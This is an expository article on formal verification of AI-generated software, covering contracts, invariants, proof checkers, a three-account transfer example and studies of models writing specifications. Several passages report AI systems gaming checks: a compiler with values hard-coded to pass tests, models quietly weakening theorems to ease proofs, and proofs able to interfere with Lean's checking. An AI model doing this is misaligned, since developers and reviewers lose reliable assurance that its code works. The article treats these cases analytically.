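# Proving a behavioural contract for AI-generated software: what the proof guarantees and what it leaves open

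## Contracts, invariants and proof obligations

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written description of what it must do, called a contract or specification. The contract states what a caller must supply to an operation, what the caller gets back, and what remains true after any number of calls. Once someone has written the contract and a proof, a computer can check each step of the proof.

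The idea goes back to the 1960s. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave rules for such proofs and expected their advantages to eventually outweigh their difficulty as programming errors grew more expensive. For most software that did not happen for half a century, because people had to write the proofs by hand. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives a well-known example of the effort involved. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Language models have reduced this work. A compiler researcher describes in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) how the coding agent Claude Code wrote a 7,800-line correctness proof for one stage of a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had earlier taken the researcher several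 months.

### Why AI-written code raises the question

The same models write a growing share of the code that needs checking, while people read no faster than before. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026).

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by following 802 developers at one software company, whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes) as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer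 wrote any comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The study is good evidence that people read less of the code, but it doesn't show that the code got worse, since developers did not have to undo merged changes more often than before.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, also found that coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% across 718 firms, but reviews took longer and sent more changes back. Their data rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. One engineer in the interview study *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing an AI-assisted implementation takes three to four times as long as generating it. The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI repositories on GitHub, humans typically reviewed a smaller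 share of the changes that bore traces of AI than of other changes, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may have more to do with who submits the changes than with the AI.

Teams that cannot read all the generated code can still test it. But a test suite covers finitely many inputs, whereas a proof covers every input, as Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization*. Even a function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take a machine about 585 years. In practice, programmers try a reasonable variety of cases and then believe that the program will always work, as Hoare described in 1969.

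That belief is shakier when an AI has optimised the code to pass the tests. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks. It can compile large real programs such as the database SQLite, but it also contains values hard-coded only to satisfy the test suite. Randomly generated tests would probably expose those values. More generally, an AI system can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, and tests can't expose a wrong assumption that they share with the code.

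### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Hoare wrote P{Q}R to mean that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, then the postcondition R is true when Q finishes. R is the promise about the result, and it applies only if P holds before the call.

Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. When the program finishes, the quotient q and remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, and r is smaller than y. The precondition P is simply "true", so y may be zero. In that case the program subtracts zero forever, but the theorem still holds because P{Q}R covers only the runs that finish. A correct theorem can therefore guarantee less than it appears to, and Hoare himself described the formula as necessary but not sufficient for the program's correctness.

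Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, used preconditions and postconditions to divide responsibility between the caller and the operation, and borrowed the word "contract" from commerce. His example is a Paris courier. The client provides a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours, but owes nothing to a client whose parcel is heavier. In software, the bug is in the caller if a call breaks the precondition, and in the operation if the result breaks the postcondition.

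Meyer's ideas underlie the programming language Eiffel. Eiffel's *ET*, the language's documentation page on contracts, has a bank account with an operation deposit(sum). Its precondition is

sum ≥ 0

and its postcondition includes

balance = old balance + sum

where "old" marks the value that the balance had when the call began. A caller who deposits −10 has broken the contract, and the operation then owes that caller nothing.

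An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every operation keeps true. For an account that only takes deposits, "the balance is never negative" is an invariant, because a new account holds 0 and a deposit never makes a non-negative balance negative. By induction on the number of calls, the balance is non-negative after any sequence of calls, however long, so nobody has to examine the sequences one by one. The programmer who writes an operation may therefore assume the invariant on entry, but must make sure that it holds again on exit.

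### From a contract to a checked proof

A proof obligation is a logical statement that somebody has to prove before a claim about a program or a contract counts as established. The deposit operation shows where one comes from. Suppose its code is the single assignment

balance := balance + sum

and the claim is that balance ≥ 0 afterwards. Hoare's rule for assignment is to take the condition wanted afterwards and replace the variable by the expression that the program assigns to it. The result, balance + sum ≥ 0, must hold beforehand. The invariant and the precondition are already available at that point, which leaves this obligation:

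if balance ≥ 0 and sum ≥ 0, then balance + sum ≥ 0.

The obligation is true for all numbers, and proving it no longer involves the program. Without the precondition it would be false, for example when the balance is 0 and the sum is −1.

An automatic verifier derives such obligations from annotated code and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples. The programming language Dafny has a verifier of this kind. The programmer writes "requires sum >= 0" above the deposit method. According to a teaching page from LEAP at Chapman, Dafny then translates the contract into an intermediate language called Boogie and sends the resulting obligations to the solver Z3. The programmer never writes the easy proofs, but the solver can fail to prove a true statement, and a harmless rewording of the code or an update to the solver can break a proof that used to work.

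In a proof assistant, a person or an AI writes the proof and the software checks it. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best-known ones. A very short Lean proof reads

example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl

where "rfl" is a tactic, a command that builds a piece of proof; this one applies when both sides compute to the same value. Longer proofs chain many tactics together, and some tactics are elaborate programs in their own right.

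None of those programs has to be free of bugs, because the kernel checks every finished proof. The kernel is a small part of the proof assistant and does nothing else. If a faulty tactic produces a bad proof of 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel rejects it. The Rocq manual calls this separation the de Bruijn criterion. It keeps the code that everyone has to trust small, however complicated the surrounding software becomes.

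A proof from an unreliable source can still be worth having. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates when it writes proofs, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. This is right about mistakes, but Lean's manual is more cautious about deliberate tricks, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. Someone who writes a proof in Lean can also run code that interferes with the surrounding system or changes how Lean interprets the theorem. For high-stakes cases, the manual therefore recommends that a person write the theorem in a separate trusted file, and that a tool then build the proof in isolation and compare the theorem it proves with the one in the trusted file.

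### Four questions behind the word "verified"

A team that calls its software "verified" may have settled any of the following four questions, but people often assume it has settled all of them.

1. Can the contract be met? A contract is consistent if it permits at least one result for every allowed input in every state that can arise. One that demands a number both above 5 and below 3 is inconsistent, and no program satisfies it.
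2. Does the contract pin the behaviour down? A contract is sufficient if it permits only acceptable results. In the strictest form it permits exactly one result per input.
3. Does this code obey the contract?
4. Does the contract match what people meant?

Lahiri gives an example of a contract too weak to specify the intended behaviour. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for a function that returns the elements common to two lists. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". An automated check then showed that an empty list always satisfies it, so a function that always returned an empty list would have passed verification.

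Another of Lahiri's examples shows that a program can be proved correct and still not do what the user wanted. Someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Keeping one copy of each number gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Removing every number that occurs more than once gives 1, 3, 4. Either reading can be written as a consistent contract that permits exactly one result, and a program can be proved to obey either contract, even though only one matches what the user meant.

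The first three questions have exact mathematical forms. Let s be any state that can arise before a call, i the input, and o the outcome (the answer and the new state). Pre(s, i) is the precondition and Post(s, i, o) is the postcondition.

| Claim | What somebody has to prove, for every s and i with Pre(s, i) |
| --- | --- |
| The contract is consistent | There is an o with Post(s, i, o) |
| The contract is sufficient (strictest form) | If Post(s, i, o₁) and Post(s, i, o₂), then o₁ = o₂ |
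| The code obeys the contract | The code finishes, and Post(s, i, code(s, i)) holds |

These are proof obligations like the one for deposit, only larger, so a machine can settle them. It does so relative to a model, which is a mathematical description of the data, the programming language and the computer. The model can differ from the real computer, for instance in what happens when a number grows too large to store. The machine may also need help, since it can miss a proof that exists. Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. A machine can dependably check a proof once someone has found it.

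Many contracts deliberately leave some freedom, for example over the order of items in a list. A machine can check that such a contract is sufficient, meaning that it permits nothing unacceptable, but only after a person has defined "unacceptable".

The table has no row for whether the contract matches what people meant. Adding one would require a formal statement of the users' intentions, which would be a second contract open to the same doubt. Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Lean's manual likewise distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and even its strictest procedure relies on a person having stated the theorem correctly.

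*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* is right that nobody can game a proof the way an AI can game a test suite, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the contract is the intended one. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, proposes building the whole review process around the contract. Engineers would read perhaps 25 lines of specification instead of 5,000 lines of code. Before a reviewer opened a change, automatic checks would confirm that at least one input meets the precondition and leads to a result that meets the postcondition, and that the proof fails when a tool inserts bugs into the code. Hickey estimates that this would cut human review by more than 90%, but the architecture is still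 largely a proposal and nobody has measured the saving. Reviewers can also misjudge a short specification, as Lahiri's expert reviewers did when they failed to catch a faulty two-line postcondition.

### A transfer between three accounts

A small interface makes all four questions concrete. Three accounts, A, B and C, hold 5, 3 and 0 units of money. The operation transfer(sender, receiver, n) takes two account names and a whole number n above 0, and returns either "ok" or "refused".

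Anyone who asks for such an operation expects roughly the same behaviour. From the starting balances, transfer(A, B, 2) should return "ok" and leave balances of 3, 5 and 0. From the same starting balances, transfer(B, C, 4) should return "refused" and leave them at 5, 3 and 0, because B holds only 3.

A first attempt at a contract has the precondition n > 0 and six clauses. Here b(x) is the balance of account x before the call and b′(x) is the balance after it, where x is A, B or C. The sign ∀x means "for every account x", Σ sums over all accounts, ⇒ means "implies", and ⇔ means "exactly when".

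| Clause | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | The total is unchanged | Σ b′(x) = Σ b(x) |
| C2 | No balance falls below zero | ∀x: b′(x) ≥ 0 |
| C3 | On "ok", the sender loses n | answer = ok ⇒ b′(sender) = b(sender) − n |
| C4 | Accounts other than the sender and the receiver are unchanged | ∀x: (x ≠ sender and x ≠ receiver) ⇒ b′(x) = b(x) |
| C5 | On "refused", nothing changes | answer = refused ⇒ ∀x: b′(x) = b(x) |
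| C6 | The answer is "ok" exactly when the sender holds at least n | answer = ok ⇔ b(sender) ≥ n |

All six are postconditions. C2 is also an invariant, because the starting balances satisfy it and every transfer must preserve it. C1 yields a second invariant for this ledger, which is that the three balances always add up to 8.

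## Writing a contract for an interface

### State and operations

The six clauses for transfer describe an account only by its balance, b(x). The bank can therefore store balances in a database table, a list or a log of past payments, and programmers can switch between these without changing the contract.

A contract can constrain only what it can refer to. The operation transfer(sender, receiver, n) has no argument for the person making the request, so no clause can require that people spend only from their own accounts. Users and account ownership must be added to the state before the contract can include that rule.

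Whoever drafts the contract also decides which operations it covers. The three balances always add up to 8 only because transfer is the only operation. If the interface also had a deposit operation, each deposit would raise the total. C1 would still be a correct promise about transfer, but "the total is 8" would no longer be an invariant of the ledger. The invariant would have to be "the total is 8 plus all deposits so far", and the state would need to record deposits.

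### Clauses that span operations, and clauses that forbid change

An invariant also applies to operations that programmers add later, so it covers a lot for the effort of writing it. According to Lahiri, one well-chosen invariant for a module can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions.

People tend to specify what an operation changes and forget what it must leave unchanged. Clauses that forbid change are called frame conditions, and the transfer contract has two, C4 and C5. Without C5, the bank could return "refused" for transfer(B, C, 4) and still move all 3 of B's units to C. The total would stay at 8, no balance would go negative, and A would keep its 5.

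The contract also needs C4 to guarantee that the receiver gains n, because no clause requires this directly. For a successful transfer from A to B, it follows because A loses n, the total stays the same and C does not change. Without C4, transfer(A, B, 2) could take 2 units from A and give them to C.

### How strong to make it

The weakest useful contract requires only that the operation never crash. A tool can check any code against this requirement without anyone specifying what the program is for. But a transfer operation that returns "ok" and does nothing also satisfies the contract.

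A team can instead pick a few invariants that rule out the most damaging failures. For a bank these might be C1 and C2, which prevent a transfer from creating or destroying money or overdrawing an account. They are short enough for a non-programmer to check, but they still permit an operation that moves everyone's money to A.

A contract for the full behaviour excludes such programs and lets other software rely on the exact result. But it takes the most work to write and review, and the team has to revise it whenever the intended behaviour changes.

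Lahiri describes a similar range of options, from individual tests, to conditions the program checks as it runs, to contracts that a verifier proves for all inputs. Teams can choose according to how much reliability they need. Work on one level also helps with the next, since a test can expose a mistake in a postcondition. Even partial contracts find bugs. Postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

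At the far end of Lahiri's range, the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it. 3DGen uses AI agents to translate the prose of internet standards into specifications in a special-purpose language. A verified compiler then turns these into code that reads network messages. 3DGen has done this for 20 standard formats. The generated programs don't need separate proofs that they obey their specifications, but someone still has to check that each specification matches the standard.

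### What an existing interface description supplies

Many web services publish a machine-readable description in a format called OpenAPI. It lists the addresses a client can call, the types of data that go in and out, and the possible response codes, but it doesn't describe the service's behaviour. *Systematic API Testing Through Model Checking and Executable Contracts* (Ribeiro, Mamede and Ferreira, 2026) looks at how much of a contract a program can derive from this description. It presents a contract language, GLACIER, and a tool, ICEPICK, that tests a running service against GLACIER contracts.

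Their generator relies on the convention that most web operations create, read, update or delete something. One of their examples is a system for managing tournaments, with separate interfaces for players, tournaments and enrolments. For the operation that adds a player, the generator infers roughly this:

- precondition: a request to read the player returns code 404 (not found)
- postcondition: the same request returns code 200 (success)

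The contract for deletion swaps the two codes. It can also refer to the player's record as it was just before the call, using GLACIER's "prev" operator, which works like "old" in Eiffel.

These contracts define state as whatever read requests return, so ICEPICK needs no access to the service's code or database. But it can't detect damage that no read request reveals.

The generator can't infer how different kinds of data depend on each other. Each tournament keeps a list of its players, and that list has to agree with the separate enrolment records. General rules about creating and deleting things don't imply this requirement, so a person has to add a clause for it by hand, as they do for rules such as "a tournament never has more enrolled players than its capacity".

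Frame conditions, which state what an operation must leave unchanged, are also missing. The inferred contract for adding a player doesn't constrain tournaments, so a service that added the player and deleted a tournament would satisfy it. The researchers did specify that adding a player leaves tournaments and enrolments unchanged, but in a separate model of the system, which ICEPICK uses to plan its tests. They wrote this model by hand in TLA+, a language for describing how a system's state changes step by step.

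Ribeiro and colleagues then tested a version of the tournament system with three faults. One operation failed to delete a player, another deleted a random tournament, and a third removed an enrolment but left the player on the tournament's list. The inferred contracts caught all three without the clauses added by hand. This is weak evidence against handwritten clauses, because the researchers say they mostly chose faults that the inferred contracts could express. They expect handwritten clauses to matter more for rules specific to an application.

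Inference also depends on the service following web conventions. The generator could infer no contracts for an online shop whose interface broke those conventions. Another service returned a success code even for malformed requests, which made it impossible to tell valid operations from invalid ones.

A money transfer fits the create-read-update-delete pattern badly. If a bank let clients "create" a transfer, they could infer from the same convention only that a record of the transfer exists afterwards. All six clauses about balances would still need another source.

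### Reviewing the specification and leaving the code unread

In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) tried a workflow in which a person reviews the specification closely and never reads the code line by line. The case study is an online-banking transfer much like the one between A, B and C, but with users who own the accounts. Farchi wrote the specification in English with some mathematical notation, and used ChatGPT to look for ambiguities, draft proofs and generate a Python simulation with three users and six accounts.

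The central claim was that a transfer never changes the total amount of money. Asking ChatGPT to prove this revealed problems in the specification before the proof was finished. For example, the draft added up the accounts instead of their balances, and it was unclear whether a transfer could make a balance negative. The proof is short, because the amount that leaves one account arrives in another. Farchi also had the simulation compare the totals before and after every transfer.

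The next addition, scheduled transfers, increased the program from 106 to 265 lines. The proof carried over almost unchanged because a scheduled transfer is an ordinary transfer that happens later.

A check may pass every time only because the simulation never produces a difficult case. Farchi therefore asked ChatGPT which situations the simulation should cover. ChatGPT proposed five requirements, such as including both a successful and a refused transfer of each type. Farchi judged the list adequate, and the generated code reported that the simulation had met all five.

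The most useful finding is that the proof succeeded even though the contract contained an error. When ChatGPT translated the specification into Z, an older formal notation, it named a source user and a source account but left out the requirement that the user own the account. The contract therefore allowed one user to spend another's money. Farchi's English specification had included the requirement, and Farchi noticed the omission while reviewing the translation. The proof still succeeded because the total stays the same no matter who owns the accounts.

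Farchi acknowledges several limits. The proofs are about the specification, and nobody proved that the Python code obeys it. The same person wrote the specification and judged the results, mostly by inspecting the simulation's output, and did not compare the method with another. The exact version of ChatGPT is unknown. The Z contracts were written after the code, although the method recommends writing them first. When specifications grew beyond a few pages, the model sometimes silently dropped parts of them. Conservation of money is unusually easy to state and prove, and the method may work less well for security or for promises that something eventually happens.

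The study shows that one researcher could work this way on a small simulation, but it can't tell us how often the unread code would be wrong.

### How well models turn prose into contracts

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make translation errors like the missing ownership rule. Its benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site. In each task, the model reads a problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The model can run Verus on three sample tests and revise its answer.

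The researchers grade a contract by turning it into a runnable check and testing it on hidden examples. The check must accept valid inputs and correct answers, and reject invalid inputs and wrong answers. Many of the examples come from "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break one another's solutions.

| Model | Contracts that passed every test |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% |
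| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% |

Newer models have since overtaken all six, so the types of error are probably more informative than the scores. Agarwal and colleagues found three.

Some preconditions were too weak. One problem guarantees that at least n − 1 of the n rectangles share a common point, but two of the models left this guarantee out. A correct program might then be impossible to verify, because its proof needs the missing assumption.

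Some postconditions were also too weak, which is more dangerous because a wrong program can then pass verification. One problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common divisor except 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

Other postconditions were too strong and rejected correct answers. On one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated formula that was too strong, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved the problem with a simpler one.

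For GPT-5.3-Codex, weakness was a large part of the trouble. 76.6% of its contracts accepted everything they should, but only 57.8% also rejected everything they should. (The literature on this is easy to misread. Lahiri calls a contract "sound" if it accepts all correct behaviour, and Agarwal and colleagues call the same property "completeness".)

The results also varied between attempts. Over three runs, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a correct contract at least once for 75.6% of the problems, but all three times for only 34.8%. Asking the model to check its own work helped only partly. Of 191 contracts that compiled but failed the tests, it judged 49 to be correct.

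GPT-5.3-Codex could usually solve the problems for which it wrote a wrong contract. The researchers could test its ordinary Python code on 187 of these problems, and it solved 153. This doesn't prove that contracts are harder to write than code in general, because the comparison includes only problems where the contract had failed, and models are trained on far more Python than Verus.

Results for TLA+ are much worse. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Natural-Language-to-TLA+ Generation*, tested 30 models on turning prose into TLA+ and found that at most 8.6% of the specifications were semantically correct. Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Prover*, trained a model for this task, and it solved 9 of 30 new problems. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* points out that models have seen nearly every TLA+ example online, so a good score on famous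 algorithms may just reflect memory. The benchmark it describes therefore asks for specifications of how eleven particular systems actually work.

Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Specifications, Better Code*, also trained models to write contracts that guide ordinary code generation. They fine-tuned five fairly small open models on about 2,000 programming tasks paired with contracts. Each fine-tuned model wrote a contract for a new task, checked it against the task description and tried to repair any defects. The original model, without the fine-tuning, then wrote the code with the contract in its prompt.

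On 1,007 new tasks, the models solved between 14.6% and 19.7% without a contract and between 17.4% and 21.2% with this procedure. Individual models gained 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. Contracts from models without the special training had helped by at most one percentage point.

The researchers also graded the final contracts by hand. Of the best model's 1,007 contracts, 426 were correct. The main defect was a missing requirement in another 276 and an incorrect requirement in 205. Across the five models, code written from a correct contract passed its tests 25% to 36% of the time, and code written from a defective contract passed at most 19% of the time. Gidey and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that better contracts cause better code, because an easy task makes both a correct contract and passing code more likely.

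The automatic check was unreliable. For the best model, it missed 185 of 481 defective contracts and flagged 211 that needed no repair. No verifier proved any of the code against these contracts, so the study provides more evidence about how contracts work as prompts than about what they guarantee.

### Two agents and an incomplete specification

A single agent given an incomplete specification can at least fill in the missing details consistently. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested what happens when two agents fill them in separately. The "gap" in the title is a shortfall in test results, not behaviour that a contract wrongly permits.

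The experiment used 51 Python classes. A class combines data with the operations, called methods, that work on it. Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents each wrote half of the methods without seeing the other's work, and a program joined the halves. All agents were Claude Sonnet 4. Chacón Sartori removed detail from the specification in four steps and measured the average share of tests that the finished classes passed.

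| Level | What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| L1 | Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| L2 | Simplified descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| L3 | Only the names and parameters of the methods | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Both columns fall by about 33 points from top to bottom, and two agents do about 30 to 35 points worse than one at every level. Repeating the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave differences of 26 to 39 points.

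The two agents' instructions deliberately added another difficulty. One agent always had to store data in lists, and the other always had to use dictionaries, which look items up by name. In the bank example, one agent might store the balances as the list 5, 3, 0 while the other tries to look up the balance of "A". The two halves would fail when combined, even though each made sense on its own.

The single agent also saw more. It could read the constructor, the piece of code that sets up the class's data, and the two agents could not. Chacón Sartori therefore ran a second experiment on 50 tasks to separate the two causes. These are the averages over all four levels:

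| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Splitting the work between agents lowered the score by about 16 points when all of them could see the constructor. When one agent did all the work, hiding the constructor lowered the score by about 11 points. Doing both lowered it by 31, slightly more than the sum of the two. Chacón Sartori concludes that coordination is a larger problem than missing information.

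A third experiment, on 53 tasks, tested whether a third agent could repair the damage. Two agents again wrote their halves from names and parameters alone, and the third merged them. When the merging agent had only the same bare specification, the merged code passed 52.7% of the tests. When it had the full specification, the code passed 88.9%, about the same as the 88.3% that a single agent achieved from the start. Giving the merging agent a list of conflicts between the two halves made no difference with the bare specification and lowered the score by 6.6 points with the full one.

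Chacón Sartori takes this as evidence that a full specification is enough to recover from failed coordination. That is true in a limited sense, because a merging agent with the full specification could ignore both halves and write the class itself. Its success may show only that one well-informed agent does well. In the first experiment, two agents with full specifications were still 30 points behind.

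The size of the coordination cost is also uncertain, because agents without the conflicting instructions might disagree less. Chacón Sartori argues that the instructions don't cause it, since it persisted when both agents could see the constructor, but the agents still had the instructions in that condition.

The experiment shows that the right level of detail in a contract depends on who will use it. C1 to C6 rightly leave out how the bank stores balances, because its customers don't need to know. Two agents that each write part of the bank must know how balances are stored, so they need a second, more detailed agreement about the data they share.

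### Do contracts only move the problem?

Kleppmann accepts that once AI can write the proofs, the hard part will be the specification. He still counts this as progress, because writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. AI could also translate between formal and everyday language. The translation might lose some meaning, but he considers that risk manageable.

Lahiri sees translating intentions into checkable specifications as the key challenge for reliable AI-written software, and believes that people can make progress by answering small, concrete questions. A user of the tool TiCoder, for example, might ask for a program that returns the elements two lists share. TiCoder generates several programs and looks for an input on which their outputs differ. The user then says which result is right. If the user says that 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should not give 2, 2, that rules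 out every program that keeps duplicates.

In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small, used benchmark problems, and tested whether people can judge examples, which is easier than judging a formal contract. Lahiri lists software with side effects, software that does several things at once, and changes to existing code among the unsolved problems.

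Hillel Wayne (2026), in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, is more sceptical and explicitly disagrees with Kleppmann's article. Wayne, who helps clients write TLA+ specifications, examined a project whose specifications an AI had written. One specification defined an import as allowed if the data is signed or the policy permits unsigned data. The property to be checked was that signed data may be imported, which is true by definition, however badly the real system behaves.

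Wayne says he sees this problem in almost every AI-written specification. The models write obvious properties, which fail only if somebody forgot a condition or an update. They rarely write subtle ones, which fail when events several steps apart happen in an unlucky order, though checking those is the main reason to use these methods. Experts get better results, but Wayne and a client couldn't get Claude to write a good property of the "something eventually happens" kind even with explicit instructions. He wrote this in March 2026 and warned that it might be out of date by June.

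Wayne discusses one project in detail and gives no count of the others. The models in Verus-SpecBench did considerably better than his account suggests, but they had an easier job. They started from a complete problem statement that defined a right answer exactly, and they could run the verifier. The people Wayne describes often have no such statement, and whoever wrote the specification in his main example evidently never ran it, since it doesn't compile. A model can translate a requirement that someone has already worked out much more easily than it can work one out itself.

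In *The Specification Spectrum*, Livshits (2026) argues that for a messy real-world application, a complete formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. He offers no measurements, and the comparison clearly depends on the task. A contract for sorting only has to require that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, which is much simpler than a fast sorting program. But the contract for transfer already has six clauses, even though a programmer could write transfer itself in about five lines.

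Livshits and Kleppmann can both be right, because Kleppmann compares the specification with a handwritten proof and Livshits compares it with the program. If AI writes both the program and the proof, the more relevant question is whether people find mistakes more easily in a contract than in code. None of these studies measured that. Farchi found the missing ownership rule by reading a contract, but Lahiri's expert reviewers missed the error in the contract they read.

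The stronger evidence supports testing contracts as well as reading them. The tests in Verus-SpecBench exposed all 49 faulty contracts that GPT-5.3-Codex had approved, without needing a program to verify. They did need examples of right and wrong answers, which Codeforces competitors had already supplied. For a new interface, somebody has to decide which answers are right and which are wrong.

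## Proving that the contract can be met

A contract can require something that no program can do, such as returning a number that is both above 5 and below 3. Less obviously, two clauses can agree on most inputs and conflict on a few. "The contract can be met" may therefore mean any of three things.

In the table, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. The letter x stands for the arguments of a call and the state before the call, and y stands for the answer and the state after the call. The sign ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and".

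| The contract is | In words | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| satisfiable | Some allowed input has a permitted result | ∃x ∃y: P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) |
| feasible | Every allowed input has a permitted result | ∀x: P(x) ⇒ ∃y: Q(x, y) |
| realisable | The system can start somewhere and keep answering for ever | ∃s: Start(s) ∧ Viable(s) |

Start(s) means that the contract lets the system start in state s, and Viable(s) means that the system can keep answering from there.

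*Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms* (Katis, Gacek and Whalen, 2015) gives a small example of a contract that is satisfiable but not feasible. The output must be twice the input and must not be negative. The input 3 has the permitted output 6, but the input −1 has none because −2 is negative.

### When some inputs have no permitted result

Checking only that a contract is satisfiable can mislead people. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes a graduate class in which six teams specified the software for a microwave oven. Each team wrote requirements for two components and used a tool called AGREE to prove three safety requirements for the whole oven. All six teams succeeded, but only one had written component requirements that a programmer could implement.

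One team required the remaining cooking time to fall while the oven is cooking. It also required the time to stay the same while the keypad is enabled and nobody presses a digit. These clauses conflict if the oven is cooking with the keypad enabled. AGREE checked for contradictions, but only by looking for some situation in which all the clauses hold, and many such situations exist when the oven is off.

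Gacek and colleagues found similar conflicts in professional work. In a flight-control system, one requirement set an output to 1 if a data link had failed, and another set it to 0 if the link reported that the component itself had failed. Both conditions could be true at once, and neither the engineers who wrote the requirements nor those who formalised them had noticed. The contract needed an extra assumption that a failed link doesn't send such reports.

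### Answering for ever

Feasibility is about a single call. A system that remembers earlier calls can answer each one correctly and still reach a state in which it has no permitted answer left. Gacek and colleagues define the states from which this need not happen:

Viable(s) = ∀i: A(s, i) ⇒ ∃s′: G(s, i, s′) ∧ Viable(s′)

A(s, i) means that the contract allows input i in state s. G(s, i, s′) means that the contract permits the system to respond by giving the answer included in state s′ and moving to that state. Because the definition refers to itself, the system must have a permitted response to every allowed input, then to every allowed input that follows, and so on without end.

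Suppose an operation must issue a number from 0 to 9 that it has never issued. The state is the set of numbers issued so far. Ten calls succeed, but the eleventh has no permitted answer, so the state with all ten numbers issued is not viable. With nine issued, the only permitted answer leads to that full state, so this state is not viable either. The same reasoning applies to each smaller set in turn, down to the empty set, where the system starts. The contract is therefore not realisable, although tests of ten or fewer calls will not reveal the problem.

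A larger range, such as 0 to 999, only postpones the failure. The designer could let the operation return "none left", or let clients return numbers for reuse. Another option is a precondition that fewer than ten numbers have been issued. The state in which all ten have been issued then counts as viable, because the contract allows no further calls that could go unanswered. This makes the contract realisable, but the service can't issue any more numbers after the tenth call.

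A realisable contract may still permit moves into dead ends, as long as the system can choose its answers so as to avoid them.

### Certifying the claims with an implementation

A person or an AI can prove each claim in a proof assistant by giving an example and proving that it obeys every clause. One input with one permitted result is enough to show that a contract is satisfiable.

To show that it is feasible, the example has to be a function f that gives a result for every allowed input. Once someone has proved that f obeys the contract, the last step takes one line in Lean:

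theorem feasible : ∀ x, P x → ∃ y, Q x y := fun x h => ⟨f x, f_ok x h⟩

Here h is the assumption that x meets the precondition, and f_ok is the proof that f's result then meets the postcondition.

To show that a contract is realisable, the example is a whole system, with starting states and a rule for moving between states. Gacek and colleagues list four things to prove about it:

- It has at least one starting state.
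- The contract permits all its starting states.
- Every move it makes in response to an allowed input obeys the contract.
- It has a move for every allowed input in every state it can reach.

Without the last condition, a system that never responds would satisfy any contract. Similarly, under Hoare's rules, a program that loops for ever counts as obeying even a contradictory contract. A program therefore shows that a contract is feasible only if someone also proves that the program finishes. Dafny requires that proof. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) relies on this in a tool that issues certificates about Dafny contracts. Each certificate includes a program that Dafny has verified against the contract, so every allowed input has a permitted result.

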